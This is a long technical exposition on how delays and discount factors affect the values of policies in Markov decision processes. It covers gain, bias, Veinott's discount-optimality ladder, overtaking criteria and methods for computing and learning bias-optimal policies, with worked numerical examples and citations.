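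For example, suppose a light is red or green and keeps its colour from one step to the next with probability 0.9. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it names the current colour, so with no delay its gain is 1. If it sees the light k steps late, and its rewards do not reveal the colour any sooner, its best guess is the last colour it saw, which is right with probability (1 + 0.8^k)/2.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
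|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

An action delay has the same effect here, because the agent must choose a colour k steps before its answer counts. The process doesn't slow down and the agent still answers at every step, but each answer relies on old information. The loss depends on how unpredictable the light is. If the light always changed colour at every step, the agent could work out the current colour from any past one, and neither delay would lower its gain.

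If each reward arrives k steps late but nothing else is delayed, the gain stays at 1. The whole stream of rewards shifts k steps later, which is equivalent to a single delay of k steps at the start.

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht show how to convert an MDP with discounted costs and constant or random delays into one without delays but with more states. When actions are delayed, the usual method is to add to the state the actions that haven't yet taken effect, since they help determine where the process will be when the next choice takes effect. The number of states then grows exponentially with the delay. With 50 original states, two actions and a delay of 20 steps, the new MDP has about 52 million states.

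*Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021) shows that an agent can avoid this expansion if its policy may change over time. With a constant action delay, some deterministic policy that uses only the original state and the time step achieves the maximum reward. A stationary policy on the original states generally does not, because it does not depend on the actions chosen but not yet executed.

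Real delays may also vary. The general model in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets each of the three delays change from step to step and depend on the previous delay, state and action. Some researchers have added delay on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* describes how Firoiu and colleagues (2018) gave video-game agents a constant action delay to make their reaction times comparable to those of humans.

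## How a discount factor puts a price on waiting

Under a discounted objective, a delay lowers a policy's value even if it happens only once. Suppose a stream of rewards has the discounted value V, and the whole stream moves d steps later, with rewards of 0 in the gap. The reward that came at step t now comes at step t + d, so its weight falls from γ^t to γ^(t+d). Every reward loses the same factor, so the postponed stream is worth

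> γ^d × V

### How long a discounter will wait for Far

Near pays 1 at every step, so it is worth 1/(1−γ). Far is a stream of 1.1 per step postponed by d steps, so it is worth 1.1 × γ^d/(1−γ). Far is therefore better exactly when

> γ^d > 1/1.1, or about 0.909

Taking logarithms gives the longest delay that the agent will accept, which is the largest whole number below ln(1.1)/(−ln γ).

| Discount factor γ | 1/(1−γ) | Longest delay at which Far is better |
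|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 95 steps |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 953 steps |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 95,310 steps |

At γ = 0.9, even a one-step delay makes Far the worse choice, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which is less than 1. For a delay of d steps, Far is better only if γ is above (1/1.1)^(1/d). That threshold is about 0.99905 for a delay of 100 steps and about 0.9999999 for a million. It approaches 1 as the delay grows, so no single discount factor below 1 makes Far better for every finite delay. Far does, however, have the higher gain for every finite d.

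A finite wait can outweigh a permanently higher reward because discounting makes the higher reward's total advantage finite. At γ = 0.999, Far would be worth 1,100 without any delay and Near is worth 1,000, so Far leads by 100. The first step of waiting loses 1.1, the same as each step under the average-reward objective, and each further step loses slightly less than the one before. The total loss is 99.7 after 95 steps and exceeds 100 after the 96th.

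Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* contains nearly the same example. An agent has three options, two of which have discounted values of 59.0 and 58.5 at γ = 0.9. These values fit a reward of 10 per step from step 5 on and a reward of 11 per step from step 6 on. The second stream gives 10% more reward per step but starts one step later, so the choice is between Near and Far with d = 1. The second stream has a slightly lower discounted value than the first, although it has the highest average reward of the three options.

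We can also use the threshold to infer an agent's discount factor. If an agent chooses Far when d = 9 but Near when d = 10, its γ must lie between about 0.9895 and 0.9905. *What is your discount factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, gives an algorithm that does this for any finite MDP. It compares the agent's policy with each policy that differs from it in a single state, and solves for the discount factors at which the two are equally good. The result may be several separate ranges, since the optimal policy can switch more than once as γ rises.

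### The effective horizon

The weights sum to 1/(1−γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It indicates roughly how far ahead rewards matter, though later rewards still count. The first n steps carry a share 1 − γ^n of the total weight, so when γ is close to 1, about 63% of the weight falls within one effective horizon and 99.3% within five.

Far's extra 10% reward justifies a delay of up to about 9.5% of the effective horizon, because ln(1.1) is about 0.095. A stream with twice Near's reward would justify a delay of up to about 69% of the horizon. For delays longer than the horizon, the extra reward needed grows very quickly. At γ = 0.999, a wait of 10,000 steps is worthwhile only for a stream with about 22,000 times Near's reward.

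Dewanto and Gallagher give a formula for how many steps ahead an agent must look before it can ignore later rewards. If no reward is larger than M in absolute value, the rewards from step n on change the discounted total by at most γ^n × M/(1−γ), so the agent can stop at the first n that brings this bound below the error it will accept. With M = 1, γ = 0.999 and an accepted error of 0.01, that is 11,508 steps, more than eleven effective horizons.

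The effective horizon is a number of steps, so its length in real time depends on how long a step lasts. Halving the length of a step without changing the agent's patience means replacing γ with its square root. Van Roy mentions an internet switch that takes up to a hundred million actions a second. At that rate, an effective horizon of one second would require γ = 0.99999999.

### Two routes to the same rewards

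Suppose two routes lead to the same reward stream, which has positive discounted value, and neither route gives any reward on the way. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the shorter route has the higher discounted value, even if it is only one step shorter, although both routes have the same gain.

The preference depends on the sign of V and on the rewards received during the wait. If the stream consists of costs, V is negative and a discounting agent takes the slower route. If a waiting step has a reward w, one more step of waiting gives w + γV instead of V, so the agent gains by waiting whenever w is above (1−γ)V.

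### Delays of random length

If the wait has a random length D, and the stream that follows does not depend on how long the wait was, the postponed stream is worth E[γ^D] × V. The factor is the average of γ^D and generally not γ raised to the average delay. Since γ^x is a convex function of x, its graph lies below the straight line between any two of its points, and Jensen's inequality gives

> E[γ^D] ≥ γ^(E[D])

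At γ = 0.999, a reward delayed by exactly 1,000 steps is discounted by a factor of 0.368. If the wait instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending at each step, its mean is still 1,000 steps, but the expected factor is 0.500. The random wait has the higher factor because arriving early raises the factor more than arriving equally late lowers it. An agent would be indifferent between this random wait and a fixed wait of about 693 steps, its certainty equivalent. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formula for the certainty equivalent of a random delay D, ln E[γ^D]/ln γ.

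The earlier random wait has an infinite mean because its possible lengths double as their probabilities halve, but at γ = 0.999 its factor is about 0.990, the same as for a fixed wait of 10 steps. Very long waits greatly reduce a stream's discounted value, but the loss is never more than the value the stream would have without the wait.

A similar formula covers delays that recur. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) splits a run at its first return to the starting state, after a random number of steps I. If v is the value of the state and G is the discounted reward collected before the return, then v = E[G] + E[γ^I] × v, and so

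> v = E[G] / (1 − E[γ^I])

This is the discounted counterpart of the renewal-reward formula. Adding an unrewarded step to the end of every circuit multiplies E[γ^I] by γ, which lowers the value of any circuit with a positive reward.

*Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) points out that any convex discount function predicts a preference for random delays over certain ones with the same mean, so replacing γ^t with another convex curve does not remove the prediction. People do not reliably show this preference. In an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues, reported by Mu and colleagues, only 2.9% of subjects chose the riskier timing in all five choices, while 12.4% always chose the safer one and the rest chose a mix. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) accounts for some of the aversion to risky timing with a discount function that is concave for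 short delays and convex for long ones.

Mu and colleagues offer a different explanation, showing that an agent can discount known delays geometrically and still dislike uncertainty about the delay. This can happen if the agent values a random delay D by something other than the average of γ^D, such as 1/E[γ^(−D)]. Take a delay that is equally likely to be 1 step or 1,999 steps, again at γ = 0.999. The usual average gives 0.567 and the alternative gives 0.238, while both give 0.368 for a delay of exactly 1,000 steps. An agent that uses the alternative no longer maximises an expected discounted sum, so the standard theory of discounted MDPs does not cover it.

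### What the discount factor can stand for

What γ represents affects the meaning of the 95-step limit but not the formulas. In finance, γ = 1/(1+i), where i is the interest rate per step, so i = (1−γ)/γ. At γ = 0.999, i is about 0.1%, which compounds to 44% a year if a step is a day. Under this interpretation, Far is worth waiting for as long as money in the bank would grow by less than 10% in the meantime.

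Another interpretation is that 1 − γ is the probability that the process ends after any given step, whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent adds up its rewards without discounting until the process ends. It collects the reward at step t only if the process has continued t times, which has probability γ^t. The expected total therefore weights the reward at step t by γ^t, as the discounted value does. The agent collects 1/(1−γ) rewards on average, so the effective horizon is also the mean lifetime of the process. Multiplying every transition probability by γ and sending the remaining 1 − γ to a final state with a reward of 0 gives the equivalent undiscounted MDP.

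A discount factor may also be used only to help with computation. Value iteration, the standard algorithm for discounted problems, starts from any guess at the values of the states and improves it in rounds. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that each round shrinks the gap between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses converge on the true values. Cutting the error to a thousandth of its initial size takes at most 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and at most 6,905 at γ = 0.999. When the agent must learn from samples, a lower γ also reduces the random variation in some estimates but introduces a systematic error. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a discount factor artificial because it is part of the solution method, not the problem.

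The distinction matters most when speed and safety conflict. In the earlier choice between a safe detour and a shortcut with a 1% chance of permanent loss, an agent with γ = 0.999 takes the shortcut if it saves at least 11 steps. This is sound if the process has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending at each step, because 11 extra steps then carry a risk of about 1.1%. If someone chose 0.999 to make an algorithm converge, the extra steps carry no such risk, but the agent still takes the 1% chance of permanent loss to avoid them.

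### When the chance of ending depends on the agent

A constant γ fits only when the agent can't affect when the process ends. Often it can, as when a robot is more likely to break on some routes than on others. The discount factor for a step then depends on the state and action, and the factor for a delay is the product of the factors along the way instead of γ^d. If the chance of termination per step is 1 in 10,000 during Far's waiting period and 1 in 1,000 in both final states, Far is worth a wait of 953 steps instead of 95.

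*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this idea to discourage unsafe actions. It gives each action a survival probability α based on how badly the action violates a constraint. Averaging over survival multiplies the reward by α and changes the discount factor from γ to γα, so an unsafe action reduces the weight of all later rewards.

The zero point of the reward scale also begins to matter. With a constant γ, adding 1 to every reward adds 1/(1−γ) to the value of every policy, so their order doesn't change. But suppose one job pays 2 per step and has a 1% chance of ending at each step, while another pays 1 and has a 0.6% chance. Their expected total rewards are 200 and about 167. If every reward rises by 1, the totals become 300 and about 333, and the safer job is better. The extra 1 is a reward for each step survived, and the safer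 job lasts longer on average.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a state-dependent factor from axioms about rational preference rather than from a survival probability. This factor also depends on the action and can exceed 1 in some places. In one of his examples, the agent gets 25 for each attempt to stay on a high path. Half the time it slips to a lower path worth 80, and the factor on whatever comes next is 1.2. The value U of always trying to stay satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives 182.5. The value is finite because the agent stays only half the time, and 1.2 × 0.5 is below 1. Pitis also objects that nobody has shown that a fixed discount factor suits general purposes, such as modelling human preferences.

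### Plans that change because time passes

Under geometric discounting, with weights γ^t, each step has γ times the weight of the one before. Hyperbolic discounting uses the weights 1/(1+κt), where κ is a positive constant. The ratio of each weight to the one before then rises towards 1 as t grows, so a day's delay matters much less if it lies far in the future.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the standard example. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day. With κ = 0.2, the $110 is worth 15.3 on day 0 and the $100 is worth 14.3, so the agent plans to wait. On day 30 the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 91.7, so the agent takes the $100, although it has learned nothing new. A geometric discounter makes the same choice on both days, because the factor γ^30 cancels from the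 comparison. It waits if its daily γ is above 1/1.1.

An agent is time-consistent if it never abandons a plan just because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when the weights it gives rewards at any later time are proportional to the weights it gave the same dates at the start. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the ratio between the weights of neighbouring dates must stay the same as those dates approach. Only geometric weights have this property, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Weights tied to calendar dates can be consistent without being geometric. For example, an agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed final date and ignores any after it has no reason to change its plans.

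An inconsistent agent can do very badly. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as it waits. An agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead plans to wait once and take the 2/3. One step later, it plans to wait again for the 3/4. Because it does this at every step, it never collects anything. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4.

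Hyperbolic weights can come from uncertainty about the chance of termination. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) sets out a result by Peter Sozou. A known, constant hazard gives geometric weights, but an agent that does not know the hazard must average over its possible values, and if these are exponentially distributed, the weights are exactly 1/(1+κt). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives a more general curve from a gamma distribution. The discount rate falls with time because the longer a process survives, the more likely it is that its hazard is low. Suppose the chance of continuing at each step is either 0.9 or 0.999, with equal probability. The chance of surviving the first step is then about 0.95. A process that has survived 50 steps almost certainly has the 0.999 chance, and its overall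 chance of surviving the next step is above 0.998.

This derivation does not by itself justify the reversal. By day 30, an agent that updates its beliefs has good evidence that the hazard is low, and the ratio between its weights for days 30 and 31 is the same as it was on day 0. The agent is therefore time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's criterion. The reversal occurs only if the agent returns to its original uncertainty every day, ignoring the evidence from its own survival.

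Groups face a related problem. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) notes that a society may not discount at a constant rate even if each of its members does. If half of a committee uses γ = 0.9, the other half uses 0.999 and the committee averages their valuations, its weights behave like those of the agent with the unknown hazard. Unlike that agent, however, the committee has no reason to discard the impatient half's valuations as time passes. Mu and colleagues show that a group choosing among single rewards at random times can avoid the inconsistency by averaging its members' certainty-equivalent delays instead of their valuations.

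An agent that knows its preferences will shift can plan around the change. It may give something up to commit itself in advance, or it may look for a strategy that none of its future selves would want to abandon, which *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) calls consistent planning. Finding such a strategy is harder than solving a problem with geometric discounting. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) points out that Bellman's principle of optimality fails under hyperbolic discounting. The rest of a plan that is optimal today may not be optimal when the agent reaches it, so the agent can't build the best plan by working backwards from the best later choices.

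## Gain, bias and the finer terms that record delay

Dewanto and Gallagher point out that geometric weights, unlike hyperbolic ones, let us split the discounted value of a stationary policy into the gain, the bias and a series of finer terms. When γ is close to 1, the value is approximately the gain divided by 1−γ, plus the bias. A one-off delay usually lowers the bias, but some delays change only the finer terms.

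### Splitting the discounted value

Fix a stationary policy in a finite MDP and a starting state, and let x(t) be the expected reward at step t. If the gain from that state is g, then each expected reward is g plus an excess e(t) = x(t) − g, which may be negative. The discounted sum of the constant g is g/(1−γ), so

> discounted value = g/(1−γ) + [e(0) + γe(1) + γ²e(2) + …]

As γ approaches 1, the bracket approaches a finite limit, which is the bias h. Therefore

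> discounted value = g/(1−γ) + h + a remainder that goes to 0 as γ approaches 1

Blackwell published this short form in 1962. The full version is a Laurent expansion, which is a power series that may also contain negative powers. Sladký (1974), in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, credits it to Bruce Miller and Arthur Veinott. It uses the interest rate i = (1−γ)/γ:

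> discounted value = g/(1−γ) + (1/γ) × [h + i·y₁ + i²·y₂ + …]

The coefficients y₁, y₂ and so on depend on the policy and the starting state but not on γ. If the chain is aperiodic, the bias is the plain sum e(0) + e(1) + e(2) + …, and the next coefficient is

> y₁ = −[1·e(0) + 2·e(1) + 3·e(2) + …]

The bias weights every excess equally, regardless of when it arrives. In y₁, each excess has a negative weight whose magnitude grows by 1 per step. If two policies have the same gain and bias, the one with the higher y₁ therefore collects its excess earlier. Cao and Zhang (2005), in *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*, interpret y₁ this way and derive the whole series of terms without discounting.

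### The limiting matrix and the deviation matrix

Two matrices give these terms for all starting states at once. Let P be the policy's transition matrix and r the vector of its expected rewards, one for each state. The entry of Pᵗ in row s and column s′ is the probability that the process is in s′ after t steps if it starts in s.

The limiting matrix P* is the limit of the average of P⁰, P¹, …, Pᵀ⁻¹ as T grows. Row s gives the expected long-run fraction of steps that the process spends in each state if it starts in s. Multiplying P* by r gives the gain.

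The deviation matrix H is the sum of the differences Pᵗ − P* over all t. Its entry for s and s′ measures how many more visits the process makes to s′, starting from s, than the long-run share predicts. Multiplying H by r gives the bias. It isn't necessary to add up an infinite series, because

> H = (I − P + P*)⁻¹ − P*

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists, and Sladký calls it the fundamental matrix. The finer terms need no new matrix. Multiplying h by −H gives y₁, multiplying y₁ by −H gives y₂, and so on. Boone and Tuynman describe the same rule in terms of rewards: each term is the bias that the policy would have if its reward in every state were minus the previous term.

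The four-state chain from the introduction illustrates what the matrices represent. State A is transient, the chain alternates between B and C once it enters either, and D is absorbing. The rewards in A, B, C and D are 0, 0, 2 and 3.

| Starting state | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −3.375 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 3 | 0 |

Starting from A, the process spends an average of 2 steps there, earning 0 per step compared with a gain of 1.5, which contributes −3 to A's bias. With probability 3/4 it then enters the B–C class at B, whose bias is −0.5, which contributes another −0.375. Lengthening the average stay in A to a million steps leaves the gain unchanged but lowers A's bias to about −1.5 million.

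B and C also show why periodic chains need averaging. Starting from B, the excesses are −1, 1, −1, 1, …, so their running total alternates between −1 and 0 and never converges. For such chains, Cao and Zhang define the bias as the long-run average of the running totals, here −0.5. Discounting gives the same number, since −1 + γ − γ² + … equals −1/(1+γ), which approaches −0.5 as γ approaches 1. The deviation matrix needs the same averaging, but the formula with the inverse still holds.

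When all states share one recurrent class, adding a constant to every relative value in the optimality equations gives another solution. The bias is the solution whose long-run average under the policy is 0.

### What a delay does to each term

Near's excess is always 0, so its bias and all its finer terms are 0. Far has an excess of −1.1 on each of its d waiting steps, so its bias is −1.1d.

Suppose a stream with gain g starts d steps late and each waiting step gives a reward of w. The delay then changes the bias by d × (w − g). A one-off delay without reward therefore lowers the bias by g per step, the same loss per step that applies to recurring delays.

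If Far's wait has a random length D with a finite mean, Far's bias is −1.1 times that mean, regardless of D's spread. The spread does affect y₁, which is 0.55 × E[D(D+1)]. For a given mean, a more variable wait has a higher y₁, so y₁ is the first term in the expansion to reflect the discounter's preference for random delays.

With the short form of the expansion, we can estimate how patient an agent must be to choose Far. Far's approximate value is 1.1/(1−γ) − 1.1d, which exceeds Near's 1/(1−γ) when

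> 1 − γ < 1/(11d)

For d = 100, the estimate requires 1 − γ to be below about 0.00091, while the exact threshold is about 0.00095. The estimate is slightly too strict because it counts the full 1.1 for every waiting step. Including y₁ changes the estimate to 0.000954, compared with an exact value of 0.000953.

The short form requires an effective horizon of more than 11d steps, which is also how long Far's undiscounted total takes to catch up with Near's. The estimate is off by about 5% whether the delay is long or short, because lengthening the delay shrinks the gap between the threshold discount factor and 1 by the same factor. The estimate would be more accurate if the two gains were closer together.

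The short form can be very wrong when the delay is long compared with the effective horizon. At γ = 0.999 and d = 1,000,000, the gain term is 1,100 and the bias is −1.1 million, which sum to about −1.1 million. Yet Far never gives a negative reward, and its true discounted value is just above 0. The remainder vanishes as γ approaches 1 with the delay held fixed, and for this delay γ would have to be well above 0.999999 before the first two terms came close to the true value.

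Some delays leave both the gain and the bias unchanged. Suppose one stream gives a reward of 1 at step 0, another gives a reward of 1 at step 1, and all other rewards are 0. Both streams have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1. Their discounted values are 1 and γ, and the difference, 1 − γ, approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. The delay does change y₁, which is −1 for the first stream and −2 for the second.

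The same holds if the reward comes a million steps late, because a step without reward does not lower the bias when the gain is 0. If every policy ends in a state without reward, the bias is the expected total reward, so an agent that maximises the bias will wait a million steps for a reward of 1.0001 rather than take 1 at once. A discounting agent would do so only if 1 − γ were below about one in ten billion. Delay therefore lowers the bias only by the reward that would otherwise have come in.

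### Veinott's ladder

Veinott turned the expansion into a series of ever stricter criteria in 1969. A policy is n-discount optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1, …, if for every starting state and every rival policy

> (its discounted value − the rival's discounted value) / (1−γ)ⁿ

has a lower limit of at least 0 as γ approaches 1. For n = −1, the division amounts to multiplying by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in gain. For n = 0 nothing changes, so if the gains are equal, the difference in bias remains. This is the property that Blackwell had called "nearly optimal". For n = 1, the division enlarges differences of size 1 − γ enough for them to count.

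The comparison is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. The policy with the higher gain wins, whatever the other terms are. If the gains are equal, the biases decide; if those are equal too, y₁ decides, and so on. A few streams show the different levels at which a comparison can end:

| Rewards | Gain | Bias | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Far, d = 10 | 1.1 | −11 | 60.5 | −242 |
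| 1, then 0 for ever | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, then 0 for ever | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1, then 0 for ever | 0 | 2 | −4 | 7 |
| 0, 2, then 0 for ever | 0 | 2 | −4 | 6 |

The gain alone ranks Far above Near. The last two streams have the same total and the same average time of arrival, and differ only in y₂. Their discounted values are 1 + γ² and 2γ, so the stream with the spread-out rewards has the higher value by (1−γ)². Gain, bias and y₁ together are therefore not enough to reproduce the choice of every very patient discounter.

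In a finite MDP, the ladder has a last useful level. With N states, each of the terms y₁, y₂, … is a vector of N numbers, so at most N of them can be linearly independent. Each term is the previous one multiplied by the matrix −H, so once one term is a linear combination of earlier ones, all later terms are too.

Sladký uses this fact to show when a change of action can stop mattering. Suppose an agent considers replacing action a with action b in state s, and the two have tied on gain and bias. At each later level n, the test is whether

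> Σ [p(s′ | s, b) − p(s′ | s, a)] × yₙ(s′)

is positive, negative or 0. If it is 0 for every n from 1 to N, it is 0 for all later n, because those lists are combinations of the first N. No further level can then break the tie.

An N-discount optimal policy is therefore n-discount optimal for every n, and this makes it Blackwell-optimal, the subject of the next section. Veinott's original bound was N. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a refinement from the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, which subtracts the number of recurrent classes under the Blackwell-optimal policy. Cao and Zhang attribute the same refinement to a paper that Veinott published in 1974. (They number the levels from 0 for the gain, so their numbers are one higher than his.)

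For instance, an MDP that offers a choice between the last two streams in the table needs five states: a start, two on one route, one on the other, and a final state without reward. The final state is the only recurrent class, so the refinement lowers the bound from 5 to 4, although the comparison ends at 2.

### Comparing running totals

Overtaking optimality compares policies by their total rewards over a long run, without discounting or choosing a horizon. A policy is overtaking optimal if its expected total reward after T steps, minus that of any other policy, has a lower limit of at least 0 as T grows. The policy may earn less at first, but any shortfall must shrink to zero as T grows.

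For a stationary policy, the expected total over T steps is exactly

> gT + h(s) − the expected bias of the state reached at step T

In an aperiodic chain, the last term goes to 0 because the long-run average of the bias is 0. If two aperiodic policies have the same gain, the lead of one over the other therefore approaches the difference between their biases. If their gains differ, the lead of the higher-gain policy grows without limit. Far's total exceeds Near's by 0.1T − 1.1d for any T beyond the wait, so Far eventually overtakes Near for every finite d.

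In a periodic chain the last term can oscillate forever, so the plain comparison may not determine which option is better. Suppose the agent chooses once between an alternating stream, which gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0, …, and a steady stream, which gives 1.4 on the first step and 1 on every later step.

| Total after T steps | T = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
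| Steady | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Lead of alternating | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Each stream repeatedly falls behind the other by a fixed amount, so neither is overtaking optimal, nor is any random mixture of the two. Average-overtaking optimality can compare them because it averages the lead over T before taking the limit. The alternating stream's average lead is 0.1, which is the difference between its bias of 0.5 and the steady stream's bias of 0.4.

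Veinott conjectured that some stationary policy is always average-overtaking optimal, and Eric Denardo and Miller proved it. Steven Lippman then proved a partial link between this criterion and 0-discount optimality. Sladký extends the correspondence to all of Veinott's discount-optimality criteria. For each successive criterion, he sums the running totals once more before averaging, and shows that the result is equivalent to Veinott's version. An agent can therefore arrive at gain, bias and the finer terms either from discount factors near 1 or from undiscounted totals.

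### Bias when every state recurs

Lewis and Puterman argue that the bias contains an implicit form of discounting in models where all states are recurrent, or where different policies have different recurrent classes. In those models there may be no early phase that ends for good, so they consider it too simple to treat the bias, as this section has so far, mostly as a measure of what happens before the process settles.

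Suppose an agent at a home state can take either of two 2-step loops. The early loop gives a reward of 2 on the first step and 0 on the second, while the late loop gives 0 and then 2. Both have a gain of 1. From home, the early loop has a bias of 0.5 and the late loop a bias of −0.5, so only the early loop is bias-optimal. Their total rewards are equal after every complete loop and never differ by more than 2. The late reward stream is the early one with a zero-reward step in front, so the rule for one-off delays gives a loss of 1 × g = 1, equal to the difference in bias.

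For MDPs with a single recurrent class under every policy, Lewis and Puterman (2001), in *A probabilistic analysis of bias optimality in unichain Markov decision processes*, turn the search for the best bias into a problem of minimising an average cost. The relation between bias and relative values explains how this is possible. Let w be a solution of the relative-value equation. Every policy whose actions attain the maximum in that equation has the bias

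> w(s) − the long-run average of w under the policy

The first part is the same for all these policies, so the agent maximizes the bias by minimizing the long-run average of w. w therefore acts as a cost per step.

If w is set to 0 at home in the example, it is −1 halfway round the early loop, where the reward has already arrived, and 1 halfway round the late loop, where it is still due. The long-run averages of w are −0.5 and 0.5, which reproduces the biases. A high relative value means above-average reward is still to come, so an agent that keeps w low on average collects such rewards early and spends little time waiting for them.

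This preference for early reward is much weaker than the one ordinary discounting produces, because it applies only when the gains tie. If the late loop paid 2.01, its gain would be 1.005 and it would be better under every criterion on the ladder. A discounting agent at γ = 0.99 would still choose the early loop, since 0.99 × 2.01 is below 2.

*Bias Optimality in Controlled Queueing Systems* applies the idea to a queue with one server and random arrivals, where a controller decides whether to admit each new customer. It shows that the gain-optimal stationary policies that satisfy the optimality equation admit customers up to some limit. At most two limits can be optimal. If there are two, they are consecutive numbers, and only the policy with the larger limit is bias-optimal. This agrees with a preference for early reward if customers bring in revenue when they enter and cause waiting costs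 afterwards.

### Computing a bias-optimal policy

The gain equation and the relative-value equation cannot separate the two queue limits, since both satisfy them. The proof uses a third equation:

> h(s) + y(s) = max over the remaining actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) y(s′)

The remaining actions are those that attain the maxima in the other two equations. This is a relative-value equation for an MDP with a reward of −h in each state and a gain of 0, so it again describes a problem of keeping an average low.

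Cao and Zhang prove that the three equations uniquely determine the optimal gain and the optimal bias, although y may not be unique. A policy that attains all three maxima in every state is bias-optimal. As with the gain, the converse is false. A bias-optimal policy must attain the maxima in the gain and relative-value equations, but it need not attain the maximum in the third.

A bias-optimal policy is routine to compute if the agent knows all rewards and transition probabilities. *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* breaks the task into a sequence of three ordinary Markov decision problems. Either linear programming or policy iteration, which improves a policy in rounds, can solve each one.

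Cao and Zhang's version of policy iteration starts from any gain-optimal policy. In each round, the algorithm solves linear equations for the policy's h and y₁. Then, in each state, it compares only the actions that satisfy the gain equation. It switches to an action with a higher value of r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′), or to one with an equal value and a higher expected y₁ at the next state. If no action is better, the policy keeps its current action in that state.

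Each round either raises the bias somewhere or leaves it unchanged and raises y₁, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier policy. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so the algorithm must stop, and it stops at a bias-optimal policy. The same scheme works at every later level, with the next two terms in place of h and y₁. Puterman's earlier algorithm improves the two terms in separate phases, and Cao and Zhang argue that combining the phases can save computation.

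### Learning one from experience

The problem is harder for an agent that has to estimate the rewards and transitions while acting. Mahadevan's 1996 survey used n-discount optimality to evaluate learning algorithms and found none that could reliably pick out bias-optimal policies. He tested one of the surveyed algorithms, R-learning, in a grid world and a simulated robot environment. It was sensitive to how the agent explored and could get stuck in suboptimal cycles, though with tuning it outperformed its best-known discounted counterpart, Q-learning, in both environments.

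The bias matters only when gains tie exactly, and noise makes exact ties hard to recognise. Boone and Tuynman illustrate this with an MDP in which a single reward is unknown. One policy has a gain of 2 and collects an immediate reward of 3 from one of the states. The other has a gain of 2 + θ, where θ is unknown and near 0, and lacks the immediate reward. The first policy is the only bias-optimal one if θ is exactly 0, but the second is better if θ is positive, however small.

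Suppose the true θ is 0 and the agent always recommends the policy that is optimal for its current estimates. If the noise is symmetric, the estimate of θ is above 0 about half the time, so the agent recommends the wrong policy about half the time, however much data it collects.

Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats actions as tied if their estimated values differ by less than a tolerance, which is t^(−1/4) after t steps. Sampling errors typically shrink faster, like t^(−1/2), so the algorithm eventually keeps all true ties. The tolerance also goes to 0, so any real difference eventually exceeds it. In communicating MDPs, the probability that the algorithm recommends a wrong policy goes to 0 for every level of the ladder, which settles in principle the question that Mahadevan's survey left open.

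The agent may still be unable to tell when it has succeeded. In the example, no finite amount of data can rule out a tiny positive θ. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can stop in finite time, at any chosen confidence level, exactly when the MDP has only one Bellman-optimal policy. They call a policy Bellman-optimal if its own gain and bias satisfy the gain and relative-value equations in every state. The same condition applies whether the goal is a gain-optimal policy, a bias-optimal one or one from any higher level.

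The source of a tie in the gain therefore matters. Suppose two routes, one of 10 steps and one of a million, lead to the same state, which gives a reward of 1.1 per step while the agent stays and also has an unrewarded path back to the start. Both routes allow the optimal gain, but the longer one does not satisfy the relative-value equation at the start. The Bellman-optimal policy is unique, so an agent can learn to take the shorter route and eventually be confident that this is correct. If the routes led to two different final states that happened to give the same reward, the agent could never confirm that the rewards were equal.

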